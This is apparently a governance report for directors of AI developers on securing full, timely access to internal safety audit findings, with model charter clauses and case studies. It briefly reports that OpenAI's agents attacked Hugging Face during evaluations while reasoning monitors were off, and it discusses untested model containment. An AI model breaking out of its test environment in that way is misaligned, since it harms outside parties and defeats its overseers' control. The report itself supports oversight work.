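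### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

At the end of 2025, each of these four companies had an audit committee that oversaw both internal audit and the accounts. The details below are as of that date, so directors may want to check them against the current charters.

Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee had a broad remit that covered operational, legal and security risks. A 2024 shareholder proposal to add AI expressly to its charter failed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left internal governance bodies to decide whether a dangerous model's safeguards were adequate, but included no commitment to give the board those bodies' reports. The charter does not settle whether a containment failure falls within the committee's remit, though an Alphabet director could reasonably argue that it does because it is an operational and security risk.

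Meta had an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee and a separate committee for privacy and product compliance. The privacy committee is an example of strong access. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Meta to let an outside assessor report directly to independent directors on privacy every quarter. The committee, rather than the chief executive, had the power to remove the company's privacy compliance officers. Meta's Frontier AI Framework had nothing similar for AI safety and left release decisions to a leadership team. Meta's existing privacy arrangement suggests that a similar one for AI safety would be workable.

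Microsoft came closest to linking safety with internal audit. Its Frontier Governance Framework stated that it was subject to the company's wider governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight. Executives made deployment decisions. Two board committees had grounds to receive the audit results: the Audit Committee, which oversaw the internal auditors, and the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which oversaw responsible AI. Each could therefore assume that the other had read a safety audit. A Microsoft director should find out which committee approves safety audits as part of the annual plan, and ask for the most recent one.

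Nvidia's Audit Committee dealt with financial controls and information security. The company's framework for frontier AI risk described risk teams with the authority to intervene in product launches, but it did not describe how those teams would report to the directors. Nvidia's models attract less attention than its chips, so its auditors may be even less likely than those at other developers to have examined a model.

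### SpaceX and xAI

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 called for named staff to take responsibility for particular risks. It did not set up regular safety reports to the board. It is also a poor guide to the present, because it predates the merger with SpaceX. A SpaceX director should ask who in the merged company audits the AI models and whether the audit committee's charter covers that work. Auditors with long experience of rockets may know a great deal about safety tests and very little about containing a model.

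All of these companies except Microsoft signed the Accord, so they are supposed to have an independent committee that receives audit reports. A director at any of them should ask for the board resolution that assigns this task to a named committee. An existing committee might be suitable, but a charter that mentions only accounts and cybersecurity would let executives argue that safety audits belong elsewhere.

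The table describes OpenAI in late 2026 and the other companies at the end of 2025, except where it gives another date.

| Developer | Committee or body | Full reports or summaries | Direct contact with auditors | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Can require reports from leadership; the chair also gets what the company's board gets; no promise of full audits | None promised; the chair may attend the company's audit and risk committee | Yes, expressly |
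| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Full capability and safeguard reports before a decision; check against version 3.0 | None promised for safety audits | The board, under its general authority; the Trust only by replacing directors |
| Google (Alphabet) | Audit and Compliance Committee | No promise of full safety audits | Yes, on whatever internal audit covers | Not expressly; the full board can |
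| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | No promise of full safety audits | Yes, on whatever internal audit covers; an outside assessor reports to directors on privacy only | Not expressly; the full board can |
| Microsoft | Audit Committee; Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Framework subject to internal audit; form of reports not specified | Yes, through the Audit Committee | Not expressly; the full board can |
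| Nvidia | Audit Committee | No promise of full safety audits | Yes, on whatever internal audit covers | Not expressly; the full board can |
| SpaceX/xAI | Check SpaceX's charters since its 2026 listing | None promised in xAI's 2025 framework | None promised in xAI's 2025 framework | The full board, under its general authority |

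## How to write the board's access into charters and procedures

A board can close most of these gaps itself by adopting rules that give directors an enforceable right to see safety audits. Directors now rely on executives' habit of sharing them. Under such rules, the head of internal audit would send every safety audit in full to one named committee. The committee would hear of a critical finding within 24 hours and receive the full report within ten days. Executives could comment on the report, but only the committee could postpone its delivery.

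The closest working model is the inspector general, a watchdog inside a US federal agency. Inspectors general must keep both the head of the agency and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*. A head of internal audit similarly works beside the people she audits and reports to a body above them. However, she may have only the board's backing, without the statutory authority of an inspector general.

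The rules belong in the committee's charter and the internal audit charter, because the board approves both. A procedure manual protects them less if the chief executive can amend it. For the audit charter, a board can start from the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Charter for [name of organization]*, a template with signature lines for the head of internal audit, the board's chair and the chief executive. A chief executive who has signed it would find it hard to object later when auditors report directly to the board. However, the template lets each company decide how often its auditors report to the board, and it sets no deadline for any single report. The model clauses below add deadlines, and a company's lawyers should fit them to its bylaws.

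### One committee or the whole board

If every director receives every report, none can later claim not to have been told what it said. But the board of a large public company typically has eight to eleven members, and O'Hare notes that the chief executive is often the only member who is also an employee. Anything the auditors send to the whole board therefore reaches the chief executive too, including their account of how the chief executive reacted to the draft. A larger group is also more likely to leak a report, and each member may assume that another has read the annexes.

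A committee without executives avoids most of this. The audit committee already oversees the internal auditors, and at a listed company its members must be independent, but it spends much of its time on the accounts. A safety committee can give the subject more attention. A company with both could leave the auditors' pay and budget to the audit committee, send the reports to the safety committee, and have one director sit on both. For simplicity, the clauses here give all these duties to a single committee.

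> The Committee receives every safety audit report in full. No company employee may sit on the Committee. At each regular board meeting, the Committee gives all directors a list of the safety audits that began, ended or stopped since the last meeting, with the most serious finding of each. Any director may read any report from an audit on the list. A safety audit is any check, whatever the company calls it, of the controls meant to prevent severe harm from the company's models, done by people who do not operate those controls.

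Without the definition, a company could avoid the rule by renaming an audit a "readiness review". A board that wants to name the subjects can borrow from the Accord. The Accord's text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.

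The charters at OpenAI and Anthropic need an extra sentence, because each company has a separate body above its board. OpenAI's charter should name all members of the Foundation's safety committee as recipients, so that they don't depend on Kolter to pass papers on. Anthropic's could name the trustees. Each company's lawyers should first check whether sharing their legal advice with the other body would waive privilege. The auditors' factual report can go to that body either way.

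### Approving the audit plan

An executive who controls the audit plan can prevent a report on containment by leaving containment out of the plan. The committee should therefore approve the plan, after hearing what executives think the auditors should examine.

Gomez and colleagues give a sample of the plan the committee would approve. It sets aside 100 working days for an audit of how the developer tests its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, 100 for the classifiers that block harmful outputs, and 80 for incident response. Each entry also lists the information the auditors will need, so if the committee has approved an audit that needs the incident logs, a manager who withholds them is defying the board as well as the auditors.

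An internal audit plan fixed for a year goes out of date quickly at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates the minimum for such companies. Updates cost little money, since they mostly take the head of internal audit's time.

> The Committee approves the safety audit plan every year and reviews it every quarter. For each audit, the plan lists the records, systems and staff that the auditors need. Executives may propose changes, but only the Committee may cancel, postpone or narrow an audit. The head of internal audit may start an urgent audit at any time and must tell the Committee within two business days.

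This is stricter than the Institute's template, under which the head of internal audit only has to tell the board about significant changes to the plan. It is closer to the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter, which forbids the head of an agency and the next most senior officer to stop an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit.

### Appointing, paying and dismissing the head of internal audit

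The template goes further on pay than the Institute's own standards. Under the template, the board approves the internal audit budget and the pay of the head of internal audit, and it authorises the head's appointment and removal.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *IIA Model Internal Audit Charter for the Public Sector* (2024) uses weaker wording, in which the governing body only "provides input" on the budget, appointment and removal. According to a note in the text, approval would be ideal, but some public bodies have no power over hiring or budgets. A developer's board does have that power, so a director who finds "provides input" in her company's charter should ask who chose the wording.

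The chief executive sees the head of internal audit at work far more often than part-time directors do, so she can still give a written opinion and leave the decision to the committee. Shares are a harder problem because AI developers pay many senior staff largely in shares, and a head of internal audit may lose money if her report delays a release. The committee can reduce this conflict by fixing the audit head's share grant in advance and not tying any of it to launches or revenue, though she will still care about the share price.

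> The Committee appoints the head of internal audit, sets the head's pay and the internal audit budget, and alone may dismiss the head. The chief executive may advise the Committee in writing. Before a dismissal, the Committee hears the head without executives present, then gives written reasons at least 30 days before the dismissal takes effect. Unfinished reports go to the Committee as they stand.

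The 30-day notice period comes from federal law, which requires the president to give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days before removing an inspector general. Notice alone is weak protection, as President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without it in January 2025. The last sentence of the clause may therefore matter more, since it removes one motive for dismissing her, which is to stop a report.

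### Sending the report

The head of internal audit should send the report to directors herself. Directors often read their papers on a secure website run by the corporate secretary, who usually reports to the general counsel or chief executive. The head of internal audit needs her own right to post documents there, because otherwise delivery depends on the goodwill of people the report may criticise.

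**Full report or summary.** The auditors should write the summary and attach the full report, because directors will read the summary first and may read nothing else. If the chief executive wrote it in the containment case, it could truthfully say "one containment test outstanding, due in three weeks" and leave out the risk team. An individual finding can fit in a single table row. In a sample from Gomez and colleagues, the row gives the risk rating, the finding (the company had deleted data before anyone could investigate an incident), its impact, the recommendation, management's response and the person responsible for the fix.

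A charter can let executives comment on an audit report before the board receives it or send their comments alongside it. Comments before delivery can correct errors, but they let executives control the timetable, and each round gives them a chance to bargain over the wording. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, an inspector general must immediately report particularly serious problems to the head of the agency, who can add comments but must send the report to Congress within seven calendar days. A short factual check before delivery is still worthwhile, because engineers may find that a containment test reported as missing was done and its results misfiled.

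Lawyers may recommend briefing the board orally instead of giving it a written report, because shareholders can inspect papers that directors received in connection with a decision. An oral briefing protects the company less than it appears to, because shareholders can usually obtain the report from the auditors' own files once a lawsuit gets past its early stages. And when a shareholder asks to inspect papers without suing, Delaware law lets the company impose confidentiality terms and redact passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

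An oral briefing also leaves directors without their best evidence that they took a warning seriously. In the Blue Bell case, the minutes did not mention the warnings, and this counted against the directors. The auditors should put the facts in writing, and lawyers should put legal advice in a separate document, where privilege is easier to defend. The committee can then question the auditors in person.

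> A finding is critical if it could change a decision to train, test, use or release a model, or if a main control against severe harm has failed or is untested. Once internal audit has evidence of a critical finding, its head tells every Committee member in writing within 24 hours and sends them the full report, with a summary, within ten calendar days. The head sends them other safety audit reports within 30 days of the end of fieldwork. Within these periods, executives have up to five business days to correct facts, and may attach comments. Only the Committee may extend a deadline. The minutes record when each report arrived, what the Committee decided and why it granted any extension.

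The phrase "has evidence" determines when the 24 hours begin. In the containment case, they would begin when the engineers confirmed that nobody had run the test. If they began with the final report, executives could delay the deadline indefinitely by continuing to comment on the draft.

### Meeting without executives

If the head of internal audit meets the committee in private only on request, the chief executive will take any request as a sign that something is wrong. Making the private session a standing item on every agenda avoids this, even if the session usually lasts five minutes.

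The charter should also define who has to leave the room. A list of job titles is easy to apply, but a company can evade it by inventing a new title. The definition of "officer" in US securities rules, which O'Hare discusses, lists certain positions and also covers anyone else who makes policy for the company. Under that definition, a general counsel who helps decide on releases would have to leave, and a director or an outside lawyer could take the minutes instead.

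> The head of internal audit meets with the Committee without executives at every regular meeting and before every vote on a major release. Either may call a further session. An executive is anyone who helps make company policy, whatever their title.

People criticized in a private session cannot respond during it, so the committee should hear from them before it decides, unless waiting would be dangerous.

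### Tiers, clean rooms and time limits

Some safety audits contain details that would be dangerous if leaked. Gomez and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors work with such material. One is tiered access, in which each auditor sees only what the task requires. Generalists read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), attack logs and results on dangerous capabilities.

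The specialists work in a clean room, a computer environment that has no outside network connection, blocks copying and screen capture, and logs everything they do. To see the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, they have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The developer can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries an auditor may make, which makes bulk copying harder. Apollo Research worked under both limits when it studied the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

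These methods suit people who gather evidence, but directors mostly decide on evidence that others have gathered. A clean room works well for the few annexes that a director may want to check. A cap on queries is pointless for someone reading a report. A time limit could do harm if it expired before the vote, so a director's access should last until the committee has decided and the auditors have confirmed the repair.

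Access tiers need the most care because someone has to decide the minimum each person needs to see. If executives decided this for directors, they would be choosing what their own supervisors may know. The committee should set its own tiers, with advice from the head of internal audit. The committee should also control the clean room's logs. Otherwise, the chief executive could see which directors had read a particular section, such as the containment annex, and for how long.

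A Delaware company can refuse a director access to records on only a few grounds, one of which is a prior agreement. If a director voted for a tiering rule, the company's lawyers might argue that the rule is such an agreement. The charter should therefore state that nothing in it limits a director's legal right to inspect records.

### Hazardous and classified details

A director can judge most findings without the details that would help an attacker, so the auditors can put those details in a restricted annex and keep everything relevant to the decision in the main report.

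| Material | In every committee member's copy | In the restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical hazards | The type of harm, how much the model could help and which safeguard failed | Recipes, gene sequences and the prompts that produced them |
| Software vulnerabilities | The affected system, the severity and the repair date | Working attack code and exact locations, until the repair |
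| Model security | The barrier that failed or that nobody tested, who is responsible and what an intruder could steal | Network diagrams and details of key storage |
| Classified facts | An unclassified note of the severity and of the decision that directors face | The facts themselves, for directors with clearance |
| Staff who raised concerns | The concern and the evidence for it | Names, and only if the person consents |

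The rule on names follows the U.S. Code, which forbids an inspector general from giving Congress information that identifies a whistleblower unless the whistleblower consents. For the biological annex, the committee can hire an outside specialist to confirm that the main report is fair. A director who still wants to read an unclassified annex can do so in the clean room.

A company's charter cannot override government secrecy rules, so a director without clearance may not read classified facts. Clearance can take months, so at least two committee members should apply before anyone needs it. They could then tell their colleagues whether the unclassified note is a fair account. Executives might call something classified when it is merely embarrassing, so the record should name the agency and the guidance that make it classified.

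Redactions need to be recorded for the same reason. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors general must report any case in which an agency restricted or significantly delayed their access to information, along with the agency's justification. A committee can ask for a similar record of each redaction and its justification.

> Only the head of internal audit may redact a safety audit report or move material to an annex. For each passage redacted or moved, the head records its location and length, the type of material, the reason and who asked for the change. Nobody may hide that a finding exists, how serious it is, which control it concerns or which executive is responsible. Any Committee member may challenge a redaction. The chair, or a cleared member if the passage is classified, reads the passage and decides within two business days, and the Committee may overrule that decision within the limits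 of the law. The Committee does not vote on an affected release until the challenge is resolved.

The final sentence gives executives who want a quick release a reason to ask for few redactions.

### Settling disputes

Disagreements between auditors and executives are normal, so the charter should require the report to go to the board by the deadline, with both positions attached if the two sides still disagree. This gives executives a reason to settle quickly. If the report had to wait for agreement, whichever side wanted a delay could get one by continuing to argue.

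> A dispute does not delay delivery of the report. The head of internal audit decides the wording and the rating, and executives may attach their objections. If anyone refuses to give the auditors evidence, the Committee's chair decides within two business days whether the auditors must have it. If the auditors still do not receive it, the report states what is missing and gives only limited assurance. If executives want to accept a risk that the head of internal audit considers too high, the Committee decides whether to accept it.

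"Limited assurance" is an auditors' term for a weaker conclusion based on restricted evidence. Gomez and colleagues recommend it where a developer cannot give its auditors technical access even with safeguards. Directors who see the label know that the evidence was restricted, for example because the auditors read the containment design but could not examine the logs.

Refusals to provide evidence should also be reported separately. In October 2019, the inspector general's office at the US Environmental Protection Agency used the seven-day procedure to report that the agency's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, had refused to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation (EPA OIG, 2019). The letter became public eight days later. Such a letter cannot force anyone to answer questions, but the supervising body learns from it who is refusing. A company's committee is better placed than Congress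 was, because it can have the board dismiss an executive or order him to cooperate.

### A release in October 2027

Suppose the containment case happens in autumn 2027. On 5 October (day 5), the engineers confirm that nobody tested the containment. The company plans to release the model on 21 October (day 21), and the committee's quarterly meeting is on 29 November (day 60). The chief executive's three weeks would end on 26 October, five days after the release.

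| Rule | Directors learn of the finding | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reporting | 29 November, 39 days after the release | They can restrict or withdraw the model and improve the controls for the next one |
| Full report within ten days | 15 October, 6 days before the release | They can postpone or limit the release |
| Notice within 24 hours | 6 October, 15 days before the release | They can also stop or restrict the tests now running behind the untested barrier |

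By the time a quarterly report brings the finding to directors, the risky tests are over and customers depend on the model. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall them. Directors could still make sure that the company tests the next model's containment. At one major release every 110 days, that model would come out around 8 February 2028.

Under the ten-day rule, the board can still decide about the release. If the engineers start the missing test and repairs on 5 October and need the full three weeks, the directors can wait for the results by postponing the release from 21 to 26 October. That five-day delay seems modest, unless the test fails. But the rule also leaves the model for ten days behind a barrier that might not hold, and the directors can do nothing about it during that time.

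Only the 24-hour rule lets the directors act on that risk. The committee could move the model to a more isolated environment on 6 October and ask an outside assessor to watch the missing test. It could also order a quick audit of the other barriers, which may exist only on paper too. Gomez and colleagues put such reviews at six to eight weeks, so this one would finish between 17 November and 1 December. It would not be ready for the release under any reporting rule, and the directors would have to decide whether to wait for it.

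When a deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. If the ten days ran from the final report, and the chief executive took her three weeks to comment on the draft, the directors would receive the report on 5 November, 15 days after the release, even though the company had kept its ten-day rule.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that a 24-hour rule could realistically inform directors nine days sooner than a ten-day rule. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026. If the notice period had started then, a 24-hour rule would have informed directors by 28 June, and a ten-day rule by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed the evaluations after the server crash. Neither rule would have helped if it had covered only formal audits, because it was responders who noticed the activity, and they saw no need to stop the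 evaluation. A board should consider applying the 24-hour rule to security and safety teams as well.

Fast notice is of little use to a committee that cannot act before its next meeting, so the charter needs a matching power.

> Any two Committee members may call a meeting on 24 hours' notice. After notice of a critical finding, the chair may pause the affected test or release for up to five business days, until the Committee can meet.

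Delaware law allows a committee of one director, so the board can give the chair this power by making the chair a committee for that purpose.

### Objections to full access

Full access will sometimes slow releases, and executives will object to it for that reason. The delay comes when directors read a report and decide to wait, which they are entitled to do. Sending them a finished report takes no engineering time. The audit itself is the larger burden, because engineers have to give interviews and produce records, but they have to do that whoever receives the report.

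Leaks are a more serious worry. A committee of four adds four readers, who may use their own tablets and sit on other companies' boards. The restricted annex keeps the most dangerous details out of their copies, and the company can give directors secure devices and block downloads. Some risk remains, because even a statement that nobody tested the containment would interest an attacker. But engineers, auditors and executives already know about the gap, and the directors have the authority to order the repair.

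Full access may also make auditors timid. If every sentence goes to directors, and perhaps later to a court, an auditor may write "opportunities for improvement" instead of "nobody ran the test". Staff may also say less in interviews. The evidence on this is thin. The committee can reduce the problem by leaving interview notes with the auditors and requiring a fixed format that gives every finding a rating and a plain statement of fact. Sending the report only to the chief executive would not make auditors less timid, because they have more reason to fear the chief executive than anyone else.

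Safety audits are few enough that a committee can read the reports, provided each has a one-page summary on top. This answers the last objection, that directors will get too much detail when board papers already run to hundreds of pages and an important finding can be missed. The three safety audits in the sample plan from Gomez and colleagues fall in different quarters, and even a company that ran four times as many would produce about one report a month. If the head of internal audit starts calling every finding critical, the committee should tell her which ones did not deserve a 24-hour notice, so she can adjust.

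## How audit findings are kept from boards and how to detect it

Charter rules protect directors only if somebody notices when an executive breaks them. The easiest reliable check is for the auditors to keep a numbered register of every safety audit, which the committee compares with the reports it has received. Outside assessors give directors a second source of findings, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly promised to send those findings to its board.

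Directors need checks to detect withheld audit findings because people who withhold a finding seldom openly refuse to hand it over. In the cases below, executives or lawyers asked for more time, shared a report with only a few people, or allegedly gave the board a more favorable version.

### WorldCom

In spring 2002, Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, was examining its capital spending. Her team found entries worth billions of dollars with no supporting paperwork. WorldCom paid other phone companies to carry its calls, and its accountants had recorded some of these routine costs as equipment purchases, which made its profits look far higher than they were.

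On 11 June, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was also Cooper's boss in day-to-day matters, asked her to put the audit off until the third quarter. He reportedly told her he knew about problems in that area and planned to deal with them through a write-down. The chief executive in the containment case gives much the same reason. Cooper refused, and the next day she and a colleague took the matter to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee.

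Even then, the other directors did not hear about it immediately. The committee met on 14 June, but Bobbitt thought it was too early to raise the subject and wanted KPMG, the new financial auditor, to look at the entries first. The full committee discussed them on 20 June. On 25 June, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of costs and had fired Sullivan. Only two weeks had passed since Sullivan asked for the delay, a week less than the delay the chief executive in the containment case wants.

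The false entries eventually came to about $11 billion. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, Sullivan pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. A special committee of WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that it had found no evidence that any directors except Ebbers and Sullivan knew of the false accounting before the auditors exposed it. It also found that internal audit had mostly examined operations and left the accounts to the previous financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, so for years nobody inside the company was independently checking them.

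### The Post Office's Swift Review

The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators because its accounting software, Horizon, showed that money was missing. In late 2015, its new chair, Tim Parker, asked the barrister Jonathan Swift to review how the Post Office had handled their complaints. Swift reported in February 2016 and recommended legal advice on whether convictions were unsafe where prosecutors had charged people with theft on thin evidence and then accepted guilty pleas to false accounting. He also recommended more work on whether Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change branch accounts remotely.

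Parker did not give the review to the full board. In 2024, he told the public inquiry into the scandal that the Post Office's general counsel, Jane MacLeod, had advised him to restrict it because it was confidential and privileged. He accepted that he should have shared it. This is his account of the advice, and MacLeod did not give oral evidence. The other directors could have known that a review had taken place, but they did not have its text.

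The legal reason was weak, because sharing the review in confidence with the Post Office's own directors would not ordinarily have waived its privilege. After branch operators began a group lawsuit in April 2016, the Post Office followed legal advice to stop treating Swift's recommendations as a separate project and moved the remaining work into its defence of the lawsuit. The people defending the company in court took over questions that the chair had wanted someone to investigate independently.

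In December 2019, the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained errors that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu could alter those accounts remotely. The directors had overseen the lawsuit for more than three years without reading the Swift Review, which bore directly on it. Nobody can tell whether they would have settled sooner if they had read the review in 2016. It became public in 2022, after a freedom of information request.

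### Peiter Zatko's allegations about Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That summer he sent US regulators a complaint about Twitter's security, and CNN and the Washington Post published it in August. The complaint is unusually useful to directors because it describes several ways to control what a board learns.

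Zatko alleged that executives told him to give the board his first findings orally instead of in a detailed written report. He also alleged that they had him present selected data to suggest progress, and had an outside consultant's report edited without his knowledge to hide the extent of the problems. For example, papers for a board committee stated that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but according to Zatko, that software was reporting serious problems on about a third of them. The 92% figure could be accurate and still mislead a director into thinking the computers were safe.

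Twitter rejected Zatko's allegations, saying it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership. It called his account "a false narrative" that was full of inaccuracies and lacked context. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dissolved the board, and no court has decided whether executives misled the directors. The case is therefore much more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of what happened at Twitter.

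### OpenAI's board from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that she and her colleagues learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

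In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey described two more incidents. In late 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told directors that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Directors heard about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

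Staff were an important source of information for OpenAI's directors. The New Yorker found that memos compiled by employees, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, alleged a pattern of deception by Sam Altman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the documents as proof that he could not be trusted. Sutskever was a director, so at least one board member knew much more than he would have learned from ordinary board papers.

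OpenAI disputes the conclusion. After Altman returned, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. This finding about why the directors acted does not settle whether everything they had heard about safety was accurate.

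OpenAI published only a short summary of the findings. The New Yorker later reported that WilmerHale had written no report and had instead briefed two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, orally. If so, the three directors who joined the board on the day of the announcement could read only what others had written about the briefings. Summers left in November 2025, so Taylor would be the only remaining director who heard the findings first-hand. A director's right to inspect records under section 220(d) does not help with a briefing that nobody wrote down.

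The most recent case involves staff warnings, not an audit. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* described emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new safeguards followed. Others had raised similar concerns for months.

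OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and recognises that it needs to move faster. The newspaper relied on messages it had seen and on unnamed employees, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI's own account of the attack supports the substance of the warning. According to Not For Private Gain, the company acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

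It is not publicly known whether any director knew of the emails. The New York Times reported that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A warning could therefore have stopped two levels below the board without anyone deciding to hide it from directors. California's complaint against OpenAI also alleges that warnings were ignored, so the lawsuit may reveal who passed them on.

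### Seven methods and their signs

Executives can keep a finding from directors at any stage of an audit, from the choice of what to audit to the way the report reaches them. The table gives an example of each method and a sign directors can look for. The Twitter example is an allegation, and the WilmerHale example rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

| Method | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An executive tells a director that she may not see a report | A request goes unanswered for five business days, or the refusal names no legal exception |
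| Delay | Sullivan asks Cooper to wait until the third quarter | Drafts stay with executives past the deadline, especially critical ones |
| Softened summary | Twitter's committee gets the 92% figure without the problems | Someone other than the auditors wrote the summary, or a rating improved between the first draft and the final report |
| Oral-only delivery | WilmerHale briefs two directors | The minutes record an "update" with no paper attached |
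| Legal labelling | The Post Office restricts the Swift Review as privileged | A factual report is marked as legal advice, or lawyers take over an audit after it finds something |
| Narrowed scope | WorldCom's auditors keep mostly to operations | The report covers less than the plan that the committee approved |
| An audit never begun | OpenAI staff warn of poor monitoring, and no audit is known to have followed | A control appears in incidents or staff complaints but not in the audit plan |

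All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Suppose clean reports reach the committee 18 days after fieldwork ends and critical ones take 41 days. Serious findings take longer to verify, so the difference alone proves little. The committee should ask what happened in the extra 23 days. If the auditors were checking logs, the delay is probably reasonable. If the draft was sitting in the chief executive's inbox, the committee has found a problem, even if every report eventually arrived.

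The easiest way to catch a softened summary is to compare the auditors' first draft with the final version. A factual correction will come with evidence, such as a test record that the auditors had missed. If "nobody tested the containment" becomes "testing of the containment is ongoing" with no new test record, somebody asked for the change of emphasis, and the committee can ask the head of internal audit who it was.

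If an audit report is labeled legally privileged, a director can ask which paragraphs contain legal advice. If only a few do, the lawyers can move them to a separate memo and the auditors can send the rest. If the board gets only an oral briefing, a director can ask for the speaker's notes and slides, then ask the auditors to confirm their findings in writing.

An audit that never began is the hardest to detect because it leaves no report, draft or delay. A director can only notice the gap by comparing the audit plan with lists that were not drawn from it, such as the incident log and the quarterly set of employees' concerns under SB 53. If three employees have complained about monitoring since January and the plan contains no audit of monitoring, the committee should ask who decided to leave it out and when.

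### Matching the register

Suppose a developer's internal auditors have finished 16 safety audits since the board set up its committee. Thirteen of the final reports reached the committee in full, two arrived only as summaries, and one never arrived. The chief executive could truthfully tell the board that its committee had received something from 15 of the 16 audits (94%). The committee doesn't yet know about these gaps and wants to check for them.

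The committee might pick four of the 16 audits at random and ask whether the full report of each had arrived. This check would have a 25% chance of catching the missing report. It would have a 61% chance of finding at least one of the three defective deliveries, but that would most likely be a summary, and the committee might then treat the problem as one of formatting. The committee would have to sample 15 of the 16 audits to have at least a 90% chance of catching the missing report.

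If the committee's assistant picks the four from the board's own files, which could easily happen, the committee has no chance of finding the missing report, because it isn't in those files.

If the committee instead compares every entry in the auditors' register with its own files, it finds the missing report every time, as long as the register lists it. With 16 entries, this takes less than an hour. Sampling makes sense when each item takes a long time to check, as when a financial auditor tests thousands of invoices. Here each check only requires looking for a number on a list, so the committee has no reason to skip any.

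The register also has to record enough detail to show when directors received a summary instead of the full report. If it lists only titles, the committee will tick off 15 reports and miss both summaries. With page counts, the committee will see that audit 9 produced a 48-page report and that the directors got three pages. A digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file, would also show whether the copy that arrived is the one the auditors sent.

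A register of final reports would not help in the containment case, because that report is still a draft. The auditors should give each audit a number when the committee approves it, or when they start it if it is urgent, and never reuse the number. Its entry in the register should show when fieldwork began and ended, when the draft went to executives, and when the final report went to directors. Anyone reading the register would then see that the containment audit has been with the chief executive since day 5. A cancelled audit should keep its number, with a note of who cancelled it and why.

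The head of internal audit should keep the register, and committee members should be able to open it at any time without asking for a copy. If the general counsel's office keeps it, someone who wants to hide a report can also delete its entry, and the comparison will show nothing missing.

The head of internal audit may still have given in to pressure and left an audit out of the register. The committee can test for this by starting from traces of audit work, such as hours on timesheets, requests for access to logs, interviews in engineers' calendars, and invoices from outside specialists. The committee, or an outside reviewer it hires, can pick ten of these and check whether the register lists the audit each belongs to. Sampling is sensible because there may be hundreds of traces, and one audit will usually have left dozens. Even one invoice for a containment review that the register doesn't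 list is enough reason to start asking questions.

### Outside assessors as a cross-check

An outside assessor may find the same weakness as the internal auditors and have less reason to fear the chief executive. In the containment case, a director who had only the assessor's report could ask why internal audit had not found the same thing, and would then learn about the draft. This works only if the assessor examines the right control, is allowed to report what it finds, and its findings reach the directors. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 vary a great deal in what the assessor examines and what it may report, and none of their published terms guarantees that the findings will reach the directors.

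Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger than its agreement with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio has a much narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

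OpenAI's four November agreements give each assessor a separate subject and a limited period, and thezvi quotes many of their terms. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. All four may publish, but only after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

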